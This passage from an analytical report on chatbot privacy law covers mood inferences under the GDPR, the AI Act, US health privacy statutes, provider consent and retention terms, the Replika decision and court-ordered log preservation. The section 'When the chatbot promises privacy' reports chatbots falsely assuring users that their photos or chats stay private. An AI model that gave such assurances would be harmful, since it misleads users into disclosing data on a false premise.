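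Users sometimes write about other people, and the CJEU applies Article 9 of the GDPR whether the information is about the user or someone else. If Ruth writes that her brother has bipolar disorder, the provider holds health data about him, even if he has never used the app, and her consent doesn't count as his.

I think, however, that the objection is much weaker against mood inferences than against chat logs.

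A provider decides whether to create a mood label, where to store it and who receives it, even though it can't control what Ruth types. Courts can also use the doping judgment to exclude trivial cases.

In the Facebook case, the CJEU rejected the idea that Article 9 applies only when a company intends to learn something sensitive. That narrower rule would be easier to comply with, but it would also let a company keep two years of Ruth's night-time messages as ordinary data until somebody decided to analyse them.

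EU legislators are revising the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus package. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data. Negotiations on the final text come next, and the CJEU's broad reading of Article 9 stands until they produce a new law.

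### What the AI Act counts as emotion recognition

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and applies alongside the GDPR. It defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data, such as facial images, that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

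Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Legislators justified the ban on the grounds that the science behind such systems is doubtful and that workers and students are in a weak position to refuse them.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret "emotion" broadly, so a company can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude". The ban does not cover physical states such as pain and fatigue. Under the guidelines, software recognises emotions if it infers that an employee is happy, but not if it only detects that she is smiling.

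The workplace includes home offices, recruitment and probation. A call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but Article 5(1)(f) does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger. A school may not require its students to use a language-learning app that recognises emotions, but someone may choose to use one.

The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, and the guidelines also accept systems that assist people with autism. The medical exception does not cover general stress monitoring, or systems meant to detect burnout or depression at work. The safety exception covers uses that protect life and health, not property. An employer could monitor stress in workers who handle dangerous chemicals, but could not use the results to assess their performance.

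#### Why typing rhythm counts and typed words don't

The Commission's guidelines treat the way a person types as biometric because keystrokes are a behavioural characteristic, like gait or voice. The ban therefore covers a system that infers anxiety from typing rhythm, but not one that infers it from the words typed. The guidelines' example of text analysis is a system that assesses the tone of an article, which is quite different from a chatbot interpreting what a user confides, but they also exclude from the ban, in general terms, any inference that doesn't use biometric data.

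This exclusion is the most important part of the guidelines for chatbots. If an employer's chatbot infers from a worker's messages that she is depressed, the ban does not apply on the Commission's reading, though the GDPR still does. The reasons for the ban seem to apply to text as well. A worker can't easily refuse a text-based system either, and the evidence on accuracy gives little reason to trust its inference about one person on one day. The best argument for treating text differently is that people choose their words more deliberately than they control their voices, but this argument is weaker when the system infers things the writer did not mean to convey.

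The exclusion is also open to challenge, because Article 5(1)(f) itself doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission's guidelines take that condition from the definition of an emotion recognition system, for consistency with the rest of the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and the CJEU could read the ban more widely.

The Future of Privacy Forum identifies further gaps. Neither the Act nor the guidelines distinguish mood from emotion, so it is unclear whether the ban covers mood detection. It is also unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as meeting transcribers. The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act, covering only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The Commission applies the AI Act's broader definition, but under the Act's preamble that definition should be interpreted in light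 of the GDPR's. If the narrower definition prevailed, a system that measured stress in a voice but could not identify the speaker could escape the ban.

#### Which duties apply in December 2026

Outside workplaces and education, emotion recognition is legal but high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The postponement includes biometric systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

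The Act also requires organisations that use an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. The Omnibus gave some providers more time to label AI-generated content, but *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, states that this extension does not cover the other transparency duties. The duty to inform people about emotion recognition should therefore have applied since August.

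| AI Act rule on emotion recognition | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Ban in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to it | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |

None of these rules gives Ruth a right to know that a chatbot is estimating her mood from her typed messages, so she has to rely on the GDPR's general transparency rules.

### The gaps in American health privacy law

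The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects health information according to who holds it. Its privacy rules bind health insurers, most health care providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for them. A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public is normally none of these. If Ruth lived in the United States, HIPAA would protect what she told her doctor about her depression, but not the same words typed into such a chatbot. If she downloaded her medical records and uploaded them to the chatbot, HIPAA would not protect that copy either. HIPAA would usually apply if her hospital supplied the chatbot, because the company behind it would then usually be the hospital's contractor.

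The Health Breach Notification Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, fills part of this gap. It applies to companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records, meaning electronic health records that can draw information from several sources and are managed mainly for the individual. After a breach, the company must notify the people affected and the FTC. A breach includes the company's own unauthorised disclosures as well as hacking. When the FTC amended the rule in 2024, it explained that health information can include inferences from data such as location and purchases.

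A mood-tracking app that combines a user's entries with data from her watch fits this definition fairly well. A general assistant fits less clearly, although the case is stronger if users can connect their medical records to it. The rule only governs what happens after a breach, so it doesn't stop a company from inferring that Ruth is depressed or from keeping that inference.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, protects information that identifies a consumer's past, present or future physical or mental health status. It expressly includes health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning. For example, the state's attorney general says the act covers a "pregnancy prediction score" that a retailer calculated from ordinary data about shoppers' purchases.

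A company needs consent to collect such data beyond what the requested service requires, separate consent to share them, and a signed authorisation to sell them. Consumers can sue over violations. The act does not protect people acting as employees, such as a worker whose employer monitors her mood.

Other states' definitions of sensitive data can lead to different results for an inferred mood. Virginia's privacy law covers data revealing a health "diagnosis", and a "low mood" label is not a diagnosis. Colorado's covers a health "condition or diagnosis", and its regulations have a specific category for sensitive inferences. California counts inferences about someone's "psychological trends" as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. It also lets consumers limit some uses of sensitive information, but not if the company collects or processes it without the purpose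 of inferring characteristics about them. OpenAI says it doesn't process Americans' sensitive data to infer characteristics about them. This closely follows California's wording, so it may be better understood as a claim to that exemption than as a general promise not to estimate moods.

### Four records compared

The rules give quite different results for four records that a chatbot company might hold about Ruth. HIPAA would protect none of them in a consumer chatbot.

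| Record | Health data under the GDPR? | Emotion recognition under the AI Act? | Health data under Washington's act? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typed message: "I've had depression for years" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stress score from her voice | Uncertain for one score, probable for a series | Yes | Probably, if it indicates her mental health |
| "Low mood" tag in memory, inferred from text | Probably | No | Probably |
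| Log showing use at 3 a.m. | Not on its own | No | Not until the company infers something about her health |

Ruth's typed confession is easy to classify because she states her condition outright. Her June message about not sleeping "again" is less clear on its own, though a company that has her earlier chats could use them to confirm the pattern.

The voice-stress score is the only one of the four that the AI Act treats as emotion recognition. It would still be legal in an app Ruth used at home, provided she was told about it. If her employer calculated the same score from her work calls, the Act's workplace ban would normally apply. Under the GDPR, the score is not special category biometric data, which covers only data used to identify someone uniquely. To count as sensitive, it would have to qualify as health data, but a raised score during one conversation could mean only that she was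 late for a train.

There is a stronger case for treating the "low mood" tag as health data because the system keeps it for months and applies it to later conversations. Used this way, the tag describes how Ruth tends to be, which is closer to a health status than to a passing feeling. It is also the record she is least likely to know about. Yet the AI Act doesn't treat it as emotion recognition, because the system inferred it from text.

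The 3 a.m. log shows how the GDPR and Washington's act differ. Under the GDPR, the log's status depends on what it can reveal in combination with other information, so a company that also holds Ruth's messages about sleeplessness may already hold health data, even if it has never connected the two. Washington's provision on derived data depends more on what the company does, so the log becomes health data when the company uses it to label her a likely insomniac. Washington's approach is easier for companies to follow, but the GDPR protects Ruth earlier, before anyone has drawn the inference.

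### Regulating the inference

Some lawyers want to regulate inferences directly. Chesterman (2026) argues in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready* that privacy law concentrates on what companies collect, whereas a chatbot can infer that a user is lonely or depressed without her saying so. He proposes "inference protection", under which regulators would also ask whether a company drew sensitive inferences, whether it needed them, and whether it used them to shape the user's behaviour.

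In 2019 the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". Before drawing a high-risk inference, a company would have to justify its choice of data and show that the inference was relevant and its methods were reliable. The person affected could then challenge the inference.

European law already treats many inferences as sensitive data, because the CJEU's rulings bring them under Article 9 of the GDPR. Chesterman's question about shaping behaviour would add a test of how the inference is used. Ruth might consent to a chatbot noticing that she is sad so that it can answer gently, but still object if it uses her sadness to keep her talking.

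The main difficulty is defining what counts as an inference. A language model that replies kindly to a grieving user has in some sense inferred that she is grieving, even if it never records her mood. A rule that covered every such response would make ordinary conversation unworkable. But if the rule covered only recorded moods, a company could easily avoid it by keeping the user's messages and asking a model to infer her mood from them when needed.

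Necessity is also hard to test. A companion chatbot's provider could argue that tracking users' moods is the purpose of the product. A safety team could correctly argue that it can't find people in danger without drawing sensitive inferences about everyone. Regulators would then have to decide how many false alarms a system can produce and still count as necessary, and companies publish too little about their error rates for outsiders to judge.

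Enforcement could itself create privacy problems. To check whether a company drew an improper inference, a regulator would need a record of the inferences the company's systems drew, so the company would have to keep more data about users' moods. A right to challenge inferences creates a similar problem, because a user might have to disclose more about their mental health to show that an inference was wrong.

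A rule limited to inferences that a company stores, shares or uses for another purpose would avoid some of these problems. It would exempt a sympathetic reply but cover the "low mood" tag and any advertisement chosen because of it. To prevent evasion, it would also have to cover a company that later infers a user's mood from old messages. The rule would still not cover a chatbot that exploits someone's sadness within a single conversation and records nothing. The AI Act's separate ban on harmful manipulation might apply there, but only if the chatbot distorted the person's behaviour in a way that caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm.

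## What valid consent requires and what users are asked to accept

Chatbot companies mostly get users' agreement through sign-up screens, long policies and settings that are on by default. European law requires much more before a company may use health data, and a long record of someone's moods probably counts as health data. A user could validly consent to a mood-tracking feature that she switches on herself, understands, and can switch off without losing the rest of the service. Consent is a poor justification for monitoring that runs by default, and it can't justify monitoring that users have no way to refuse.

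### The elements of valid consent

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must give it through a statement or a clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. People must be able to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. For special category data, consent must also be explicit, which means they must expressly agree to a stated use, for example by ticking an empty box next to a sentence that describes it.

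A company can usually answer Ruth's messages without her consent because its contract with her requires it to. But neither a contract nor legitimate interests are enough for processing health data, so the stricter rules for such data matter most if the company's long-term profile of Ruth reveals something about her mental health.

Ruth's consent is informed only if she knows who will use her data and why. She can't learn from a promise to "personalise your experience" that the service may keep a note reading "low mood since March". The company could easily tell her, because it chose to create such notes. The age of her consent is a harder problem, because Ruth may have accepted the terms two years before her father died, and the company would still be relying on that acceptance when its system began making inferences about her grief.

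Specific consent means a separate choice for each purpose. A user might want the chatbot to notice when she is sad, tolerate a check for suicidal intent, and refuse to let the company train new models on what she wrote about her father. A single "agree" button doesn't let her make these choices separately.

A user's choice is free only if she can refuse without suffering for it. An imbalance of power can also make consent invalid, as it often does between an employer and a worker. Regulators are suspicious of companies that demand consent to something their service doesn't need. A company that runs a companion app can plausibly argue that the app needs to remember its users, since memory is a large part of what they came for, but it is much harder to argue that the app must train its next model on their conversations in order to talk to them.

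The right to withdraw consent causes the most trouble for monitoring for signs of danger. ChatGPT continues a limited form of this monitoring even when a user switches memory off, so the monitoring can't be based on the user's consent. The GDPR lets companies process health data to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. That condition fits an unconscious patient better than a user who is typing messages. A law that authorised crisis detection and set safeguards for it would be a firmer legal basis.

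American law relies more on disclosure. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of "notice and consent", in which a company publishes its practices and consumers have to investigate them and decide whether to use the service. Even California's privacy act does not prohibit companies from collecting personal data.

### What the large providers' policies contain

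King and colleagues examined six American companies that, by some estimates, account for nearly 90% of the American chatbot market: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened new accounts to find the documents that users encounter at sign-up and in the settings. They coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California law.

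All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some offered no way to opt out. Four appeared to train on children's chats. The policies often lacked essential information, and users had to read a lot to piece together the rest. OpenAI's rules alone spanned at least six documents.

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026). He read the policies, help pages and settings that applied to adults with personal accounts in February 2026, but did not audit what the companies did with the data.

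| Service | Trains on chats by default? | What a user loses by opting out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Nothing stated |
| Gemini | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Saved chat history |
| Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | Nothing stated |
| Grok | Yes | Nothing stated |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear |

Gemini has the worst terms of the four services with clear rules. One setting saves a user's chats and allows Google to train on them, so Ruth couldn't save her conversations about her father without allowing training. A provider can separate the two, as ChatGPT does. Claude's training setting also determines how long Anthropic keeps the data.

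A setting that is on by default can't establish consent under the GDPR, because a user who does nothing has not agreed to anything. Providers can still argue that they have a legitimate interest in training and that the opt-out protects anyone who objects. This argument is reasonable for questions about spreadsheets, but it fails for Ruth's messages about insomnia and antidepressants if those messages are health data.

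How a company presents the choice also matters. Anthropic showed existing users the training setting when it changed its default, and shows it to new users during sign-up, which is better than leaving them to find it. OpenAI labels its equivalent "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues, whom Christakis quotes, call this "guiltshaming" because it makes refusal seem selfish. The label is also vague, since "improvement" can cover training new models, refining safety classifiers, fixing bugs and developing products, and a user might well accept some of these and refuse others.

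#### Feedback clicks and other exceptions

Opting out doesn't always keep a conversation out of training. If a ChatGPT or Grok user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, the provider may train on the entire conversation. Christakis found a warning about this on a Grok help page but not on the screen where users opt out.

Providers have a decent reason to want the conversation, since a rating is hard to interpret without it. But Ruth's thumbs-up means only that she liked a reply, not that she has changed her mind about training, and she may have written far more about her father earlier in the chat than in the exchange she rated. A short notice after the click, letting users choose whether to send the conversation with the rating, would solve most of the problem.

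Another exception lets Anthropic use conversations flagged by its classifiers to improve its safety models, even if the user has opted out of training. The opt-out may therefore protect people who write about suicide less than it protects most users. There is a good argument for this exception, because a classifier never trained on real crises will probably miss more of them. But a public benefit isn't evidence that the users agreed.

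#### Who says that people may read the chats

All five providers in Christakis's study reserve the right to let people read conversations, for purposes such as safety, investigating misuse and improving the product. Only Google gives a blunt warning, telling users on its Gemini privacy page not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". The other companies mostly cover human review in policies and help pages.

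Google's candid warning is useful, but it doesn't transfer the company's legal duties to users. In 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities said of ChatGPT that a company can't make users responsible for the personal data they type. The warning also fits poorly with a product that responds warmly when people confide in it.

Google and Anthropic disconnect chats from users' accounts before reviewers see them, which makes users harder to identify, though names and unusual details in the text may still reveal who they are. None of the five tells users when a reviewer has been given a particular conversation. Christakis recommends notifying users where feasible, or giving them a log of who had access. Notification would make human review much easier to understand, but it would need exceptions, since learning that a reviewer has read their chat could frighten someone in the middle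 of a crisis.

### What romantic platforms claim

Romantic platforms invite users to disclose more intimate information than general assistants do, and some give users less choice about what happens to it. In *The Governance of Intimacy*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed the privacy policies and terms of service of three Western products (Replika, Nomi and Grok's companion Ani) and three Chinese ones (Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye). Two researchers coded the documents independently, and the others checked their work.

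The platforms broadly reserve the right to use conversations to train or improve their systems, but only three offer a way to refuse. Grok has a setting, Zhumengdao requires users to contact the company, and Maoxiang offers both. The three Western platforms also allow authorised staff to review content.

Several platforms treat continued use as consent to new terms. Outside Europe, Grok's terms let the company announce a change just by updating the date at the top of the document, so a user who keeps talking to her companion may not know the terms have changed. Continued use may be enough to change a contract in some countries, but it is not the clear action that the GDPR requires for consent.

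The terms also contain very broad copyright licences. Replika's is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", and Grok's allows the company to share content for "any purpose". Zhan and colleagues argue that such licences cancel out the opt-outs. This is a fair criticism of how the documents read together, but it overstates the licences' effect in Europe, where a copyright licence does not replace a legal basis for using personal data. But users can hardly know that, and someone who reads "irrevocable" may reasonably conclude that objecting is pointless.

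### The Replika decision

*Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, is the most detailed official account of how a companion chatbot's maker justified its use of personal data. It concerns Luka, the American company that makes Replika. Luka presented Replika as a way for people to improve and track their mood. Users could set up their companion as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor.

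On 2 February 2023, after press reports and its own preliminary checks, the Garante temporarily restricted Luka's use of Italians' data, and Luka blocked access from Italy. In June the Garante suspended the restriction on several conditions, including a better privacy policy and age checks. In its 2025 decision, the Garante assessed Replika as it was on 2 February 2023.

Luka told the Garante that it processed chats because it needed them to provide the service under its contract with users. It claimed a legitimate interest in developing its model using users' ratings and short, de-identified snippets of conversation. For sensitive data, it argued that users had given explicit consent by sharing the information spontaneously.

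Luka's argument has some merit, since a woman who tells a chatbot that she is depressed obviously wants it to take that into account when it replies. But explicit consent requires a statement about what the company may do with the information, and she has only made a statement about her health. If confiding in a chatbot counted as explicit consent, Article 9 would place almost no limit on chatbot companies, and the users who disclosed the most would have the least protection. The Garante recorded Luka's argument but did not rule on it.

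The Garante found that Luka had failed to identify a legal basis for each of its uses of personal data. The privacy policy mentioned providing the service, consent and other legal authorisation, but did not connect any of these to a particular use. It gave no legal basis for developing the model. Luka later submitted an impact assessment that named legitimate interest as a legal basis, but it was undated and didn't include the required assessment of that interest.

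The Garante also found violations of the rules on transparency and on protecting children. The privacy policy was only in English and did not explain how long Luka kept data. Luka maintained that Replika was for adults, yet it had asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and had no mechanism to block people who said they were under 18. The Garante dropped a separate charge about children's consent, reasoning that Luka did not need a legal basis for serving children because it did not offer them the service. That reasoning seems generous to Luka, since its sign-up process let children in.

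The Garante fined Luka €5 million, according to *AI*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board. The regulator also gave Luka 30 days to fix the remaining problems and reserved the right to open a separate inquiry into whether the company's legal bases were adequate. The decision supports the rule that a company must match each use of data to a legal basis, but it does not settle whether contract, legitimate interest or consent can be the legal basis for a chatbot that tracks its users' moods.

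Luka's appeal is pending, and jurisdiction may be an issue. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI on jurisdictional grounds, without examining the alleged violations, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026). Luka had told the Garante that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch authority in charge. The Garante rejected this because Luka did not name the Dutch company, so Luka may have a weaker argument than OpenAI.

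Whatever happens on appeal, the case has already changed the product. By February 2024 Luka had added an age gate and listed a legal basis for each use of data in its policy. After the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI also made changes that outlasted its fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that within weeks the company added a privacy notice, a training opt-out and age checks.

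### What users understand and want

Many users of AI companions know that the company may keep and use what they write, but doubt they can do much about it. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 people, ten of whom mainly used Replika. Participants generally trusted the companion but were sceptical of the company behind it. Some used fake names or withheld photographs, and one had researched the privacy rules from the first day. Most felt they controlled what they typed but not what happened to it afterwards. One participant assumed the company would keep a copy of any chat a user deleted.

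Several users were more worried about the company losing their conversations than about it having too much data. For them, deleting the record would destroy part of a relationship they valued. Privacy law, however, tends to assume that people want companies to hold less data about them.

*Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 adults from Asia, Europe and North America who had had romantic relationships with AI. All 17 became more open as they grew attached. Eleven worried that other people might see their conversations, and seven worried about how the platforms monitored or used those conversations. One woman found the setting for opting out of training "hidden away in a corner" and felt that the company had deceived her all along.

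Users' privacy concerns also change over time. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026) analysed 2,909 Reddit posts from November 2024 to November 2025. At sign-up, users objected to identity checks that seemed excessive for a companion app. Later they worried about who could read conversations that had become more like a diary, and contradictory signals about data use made them feel watched. When they wanted to leave, they found it hard to delete what they had shared. The researchers searched for posts about privacy, so their sample can't be used to estimate how many users have these concerns.

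None of these studies can give reliable percentages for companion users, and they mostly leave out people who distrust the apps enough to avoid them. Larger surveys of the public suggest more resistance. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey that Christakis cites, 45% of American adults thought that chatbot companies should never store health information, and fewer than 29% accepted its use for training. He also cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

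### When the chatbot promises privacy

Some users ask the chatbot itself whether what they share will stay private, and its answer can be false. One woman whom Ma and colleagues interviewed wanted to send her AI partner a photograph but was worried about privacy. It told her it would not store the picture, and she sent one. She was using ChatGPT, which normally keeps uploaded images with the chat. The language model had no control over what OpenAI's servers stored, so it could not guarantee this.

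In work cited by Azam and colleagues, Ragab and colleagues tested romantic chatbots and found that the chatbots' assurances about privacy contradicted the companies' formal policies. A user could learn the truth by reading the policy, but she is more likely to ask the companion she already trusts.

In February 2026, Christakis asked five general assistants whether unpublished academic ideas could leak to other users. Each first called the risk very low, extremely low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as opting out of training or withholding the most original ideas. Claude's answer also included accurate details about Anthropic's policy. Christakis asked only one question, and it was about research rather than feelings, so the test can't show how often chatbots mislead distressed users. It does show that a user who reads only the first line of an answer may come away too confident.

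False reassurance about privacy weakens a company's claim that its users gave informed consent. If a user asks, "Is this just between us?" and the chatbot says yes, the company can't sensibly rely on a policy she accepted two years earlier that says otherwise. Providers could reduce the problem by having the app check the user's settings, such as whether her chats are used for training, and answer privacy questions with fixed text that reflects them, rather than text generated by the language model.

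### Whether consent can justify mood monitoring

Sceptics argue that even an honest company with clear settings could not obtain valid consent to continuous mood monitoring, partly because users can't foresee what a system will infer. A user who understands that the service stores her chats still can't predict that messages about a eulogy, a change of medication and a bad night will together suggest a relapse into depression, especially if a model that doesn't exist yet draws the inference.

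Consent does not require perfect foresight. Patients agree to operations without understanding every possible complication, and the GDPR requires companies to explain their purposes, not to predict each result. Companies can also ask for consent in stages. With layered consent, the user first sees a short, plain statement and can open the details. With a just-in-time notice, the app asks at the relevant moment, such as when it is about to save "low mood since March". Azam and colleagues cite earlier research that found privacy notices work better when they are timely and let people act on them.

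A just-in-time notice would answer much of the objection, because Ruth wouldn't need to foresee an inference the app had shown her. But at 2:10 a.m. she may not want to decide whether to approve the label "possible depression", and if the app prompts her every night, she will soon click without reading. A weekly list of new inferences, which the system discards unless she keeps them, would probably work better. If the company later wants to analyse her old messages in a new way, it should ask for her consent again.

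Attachment also raises doubt about whether users consent freely. One of Ma and colleagues' participants felt she had to choose between her AI partner and privacy, and said, "I'm gonna choose her over privacy every single day." A company has a great deal of power over someone in her position if it designs a companion to be lovable and then makes access depend on accepting new terms. Zhan and colleagues want new forms of consent that account for emotional dependency and the difficulty of removing someone's data from a model after training.

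Defenders of consent reply that adults make many of their most important decisions while attached to someone. Nobody thinks a man's agreement to share a bank account with his wife is invalid because he loves her. People who want a companion that remembers them understand the main benefit of memory, and a ban meant to protect them would take away what they value. The users Chiu and Foote interviewed were not helpless, since some of them were careful about names and photographs.

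This reply is convincing for memory but not for much else. A user who wants her companion to remember her father's name wants that for its own sake. If she also lets the company train on what she says about her grief, she may be agreeing only to keep the companion. The remedy is to let her refuse training without losing the companion or its memory. Her attachment would then matter much less. ChatGPT's training setting suggests that this is feasible.

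The two objections also make it hard to choose when to ask for consent. At sign-up a user is free to walk away but has little idea of what she will later confide. By the time she knows what is in the record, perhaps two years later, leaving would hurt. A company could request very little at the start and ask again periodically, provided the companion kept working if she said no.

When an online service relies on consent, the GDPR lets children consent for themselves from the age of 16, and member states can lower this to 13. For younger children, a parent must give or authorise consent. Even though a 16-year-old can legally consent alone, they are no better than an adult at predicting what a system will infer, and may become attached to it more easily.

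Parental consent solves the legal problem for younger children but may drive away some of those who most need help. Most of the young people in RAND's survey who had turned to a chatbot when distressed had told nobody. A 12-year-old who has to ask her father for permission may not confide in a chatbot or anyone else. But a parent may know about a child's vulnerabilities that a chatbot company doesn't, and can object to a bad product on the child's behalf.

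A company also has to know which users are children, and checking means collecting more data about everyone. The Reddit users resented requests for identity documents, among other things. The alternative is to infer age from conversations. Luka told the Garante that it would use language analysis to detect minors, but the Garante found that Replika asked users to confirm their age only if they plainly stated that they were under 18. It ordered Luka to improve its checks. A more sensitive system would catch more children, but it would also have to analyse adults' private conversations.

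## How long the records are kept and what deletion removes

Deleting a conversation from ChatGPT or Claude removes it from the user's view immediately, and normally from the company's main systems within 30 days. Other copies can last much longer. Google can keep a chat that a reviewer has read for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Anthropic can keep a safety score for seven years. No company can reliably remove a conversation from a model already trained on it. A court can also suspend deletion, as one did for most ChatGPT users in 2025.

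### What "delete" does to each record

Suppose that in July Ruth deletes her June conversation about her father. It disappears from her history immediately, and according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, even the company's support staff can't restore it. Archiving the chat would only have hidden it. ChatGPT may save files separately from the chat, so if Ruth had uploaded the eulogy, she might also have to delete it from her file library. The line about her father in ChatGPT's memory can also remain after the chat is deleted.

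The provider's servers also hold logs. OpenAI and Anthropic normally delete these within 30 days of the user's request, and Christakis reports the same window for Grok. OpenAI exempts chats it has already de-identified (separated from the user's account and stripped of identifying details) and data it must keep for security or legal reasons, and it sets no maximum period for either. Backups can add to the delay. OpenAI allows up to 30 more days for backups of some files in business workspaces but gives no figure for personal chats.

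Safety records follow different rules. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets a limit of two years for conversations that automated systems flag as breaches of the usage policy, and seven years for the classification scores. Grief doesn't breach the policy, so Ruth's message shouldn't trigger these periods, but a classifier could flag it by mistake. Anthropic could then delete the conversation after two years and keep the score for another five, when nobody could check the flag against what she had written. OpenAI gives no period for its safety summaries.

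Human review creates another copy of the chat. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) explains that deleting the original chat does not delete this copy, because Google disconnects the copy from the user's account. Disconnecting it helps protect Ruth's identity but also leaves her with no control over it.

Deleting a conversation that is in a training set can keep it out of future models. Anthropic promises this, but it does not remove the conversation from training runs already in progress. After training, the text remains as an influence on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its replies. Ruth can't delete that influence, and engineers have no reliable way to isolate it.

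A model's weights do not normally contain a retrievable copy of each chat, but models do memorise some text. Christakis cites researchers at Stanford and Yale who got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of a Harry Potter novel. The researchers could start from a known passage of a famous book, but a stranger trying to extract Ruth's message wouldn't know how it began. Memorisation probably poses little risk to her, and much less than an ordinary log that someone can open and read.

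### Retention periods compared

The periods below come from the retention pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. "None given" means the page sets no period for that record.

| Record | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat the user never deletes | No limit | None given | 18 months by default |
| Chat the user deletes | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | None given |
| Temporary or incognito chat | Up to 30 days | None given | 72 hours |
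| Copy kept for training | None given | Up to 5 years | None given |
| Chat read by a reviewer | None given | None given | Up to 3 years |
| Feedback and related data | None given | 5 years | Up to 3 years |
| Chat flagged for a policy breach | None given | Up to 2 years | None given |
| Safety score | None given | Up to 7 years | None given |

Anthropic's periods look long partly because it is more open about them, and a company that gives no figure may keep the same record for longer. Google's 18-month default is the best of the three for somebody who never deletes anything, but it would still cover Ruth's bereavement, change of medication and possible relapse. Users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or no limit. Google also keeps some data until the user closes her account, including how often she uses Gemini, which can become a signal of her mood.

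Claude's training setting also changes the retention period. According to Christakis, back-end storage is limited to 30 days for users who refuse training, but Anthropic may keep de-identified data for up to five years if they agree. The longer period applies to new chats and to old ones that the user resumes. If Ruth agreed to training and then resumed her March conversation about the eulogy, the longer period would apply to that conversation unless she deleted it.

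Anthropic has a reason to keep training data for more than a month, because developing a model takes longer than that. But someone may be happy to help improve Claude without wanting the company to hold an account of her grief for five years. Christakis recommends separating the choice to allow training from the choice to accept longer retention. The GDPR doesn't set a maximum retention period, but a company may keep identifiable data only for as long as its purpose requires, so it has to be able to justify the period it chooses.

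### The court order that suspended deletion

In late 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. The plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and deleted chats might contain evidence. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

The order covered free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and most business customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not cover Enterprise or Edu accounts. Willison (2025) notes in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that it even covered private chats. A user who deleted a conversation about suicide that summer could no longer rely on OpenAI's promise to erase it within 30 days.

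OpenAI asked District Judge Sidney Stein to reconsider, and he refused in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is plausible, but the preservation order also applied to everyone who had deleted a chat because it was private.

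Wang ended the obligation with a new order on 9 October 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. OpenAI says its obligation ended on 26 September. Logs already saved remained accessible in the case, and OpenAI had to keep data from accounts that the Times had flagged. In late October, the company still held some user data from April to September 2025 in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. It said it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

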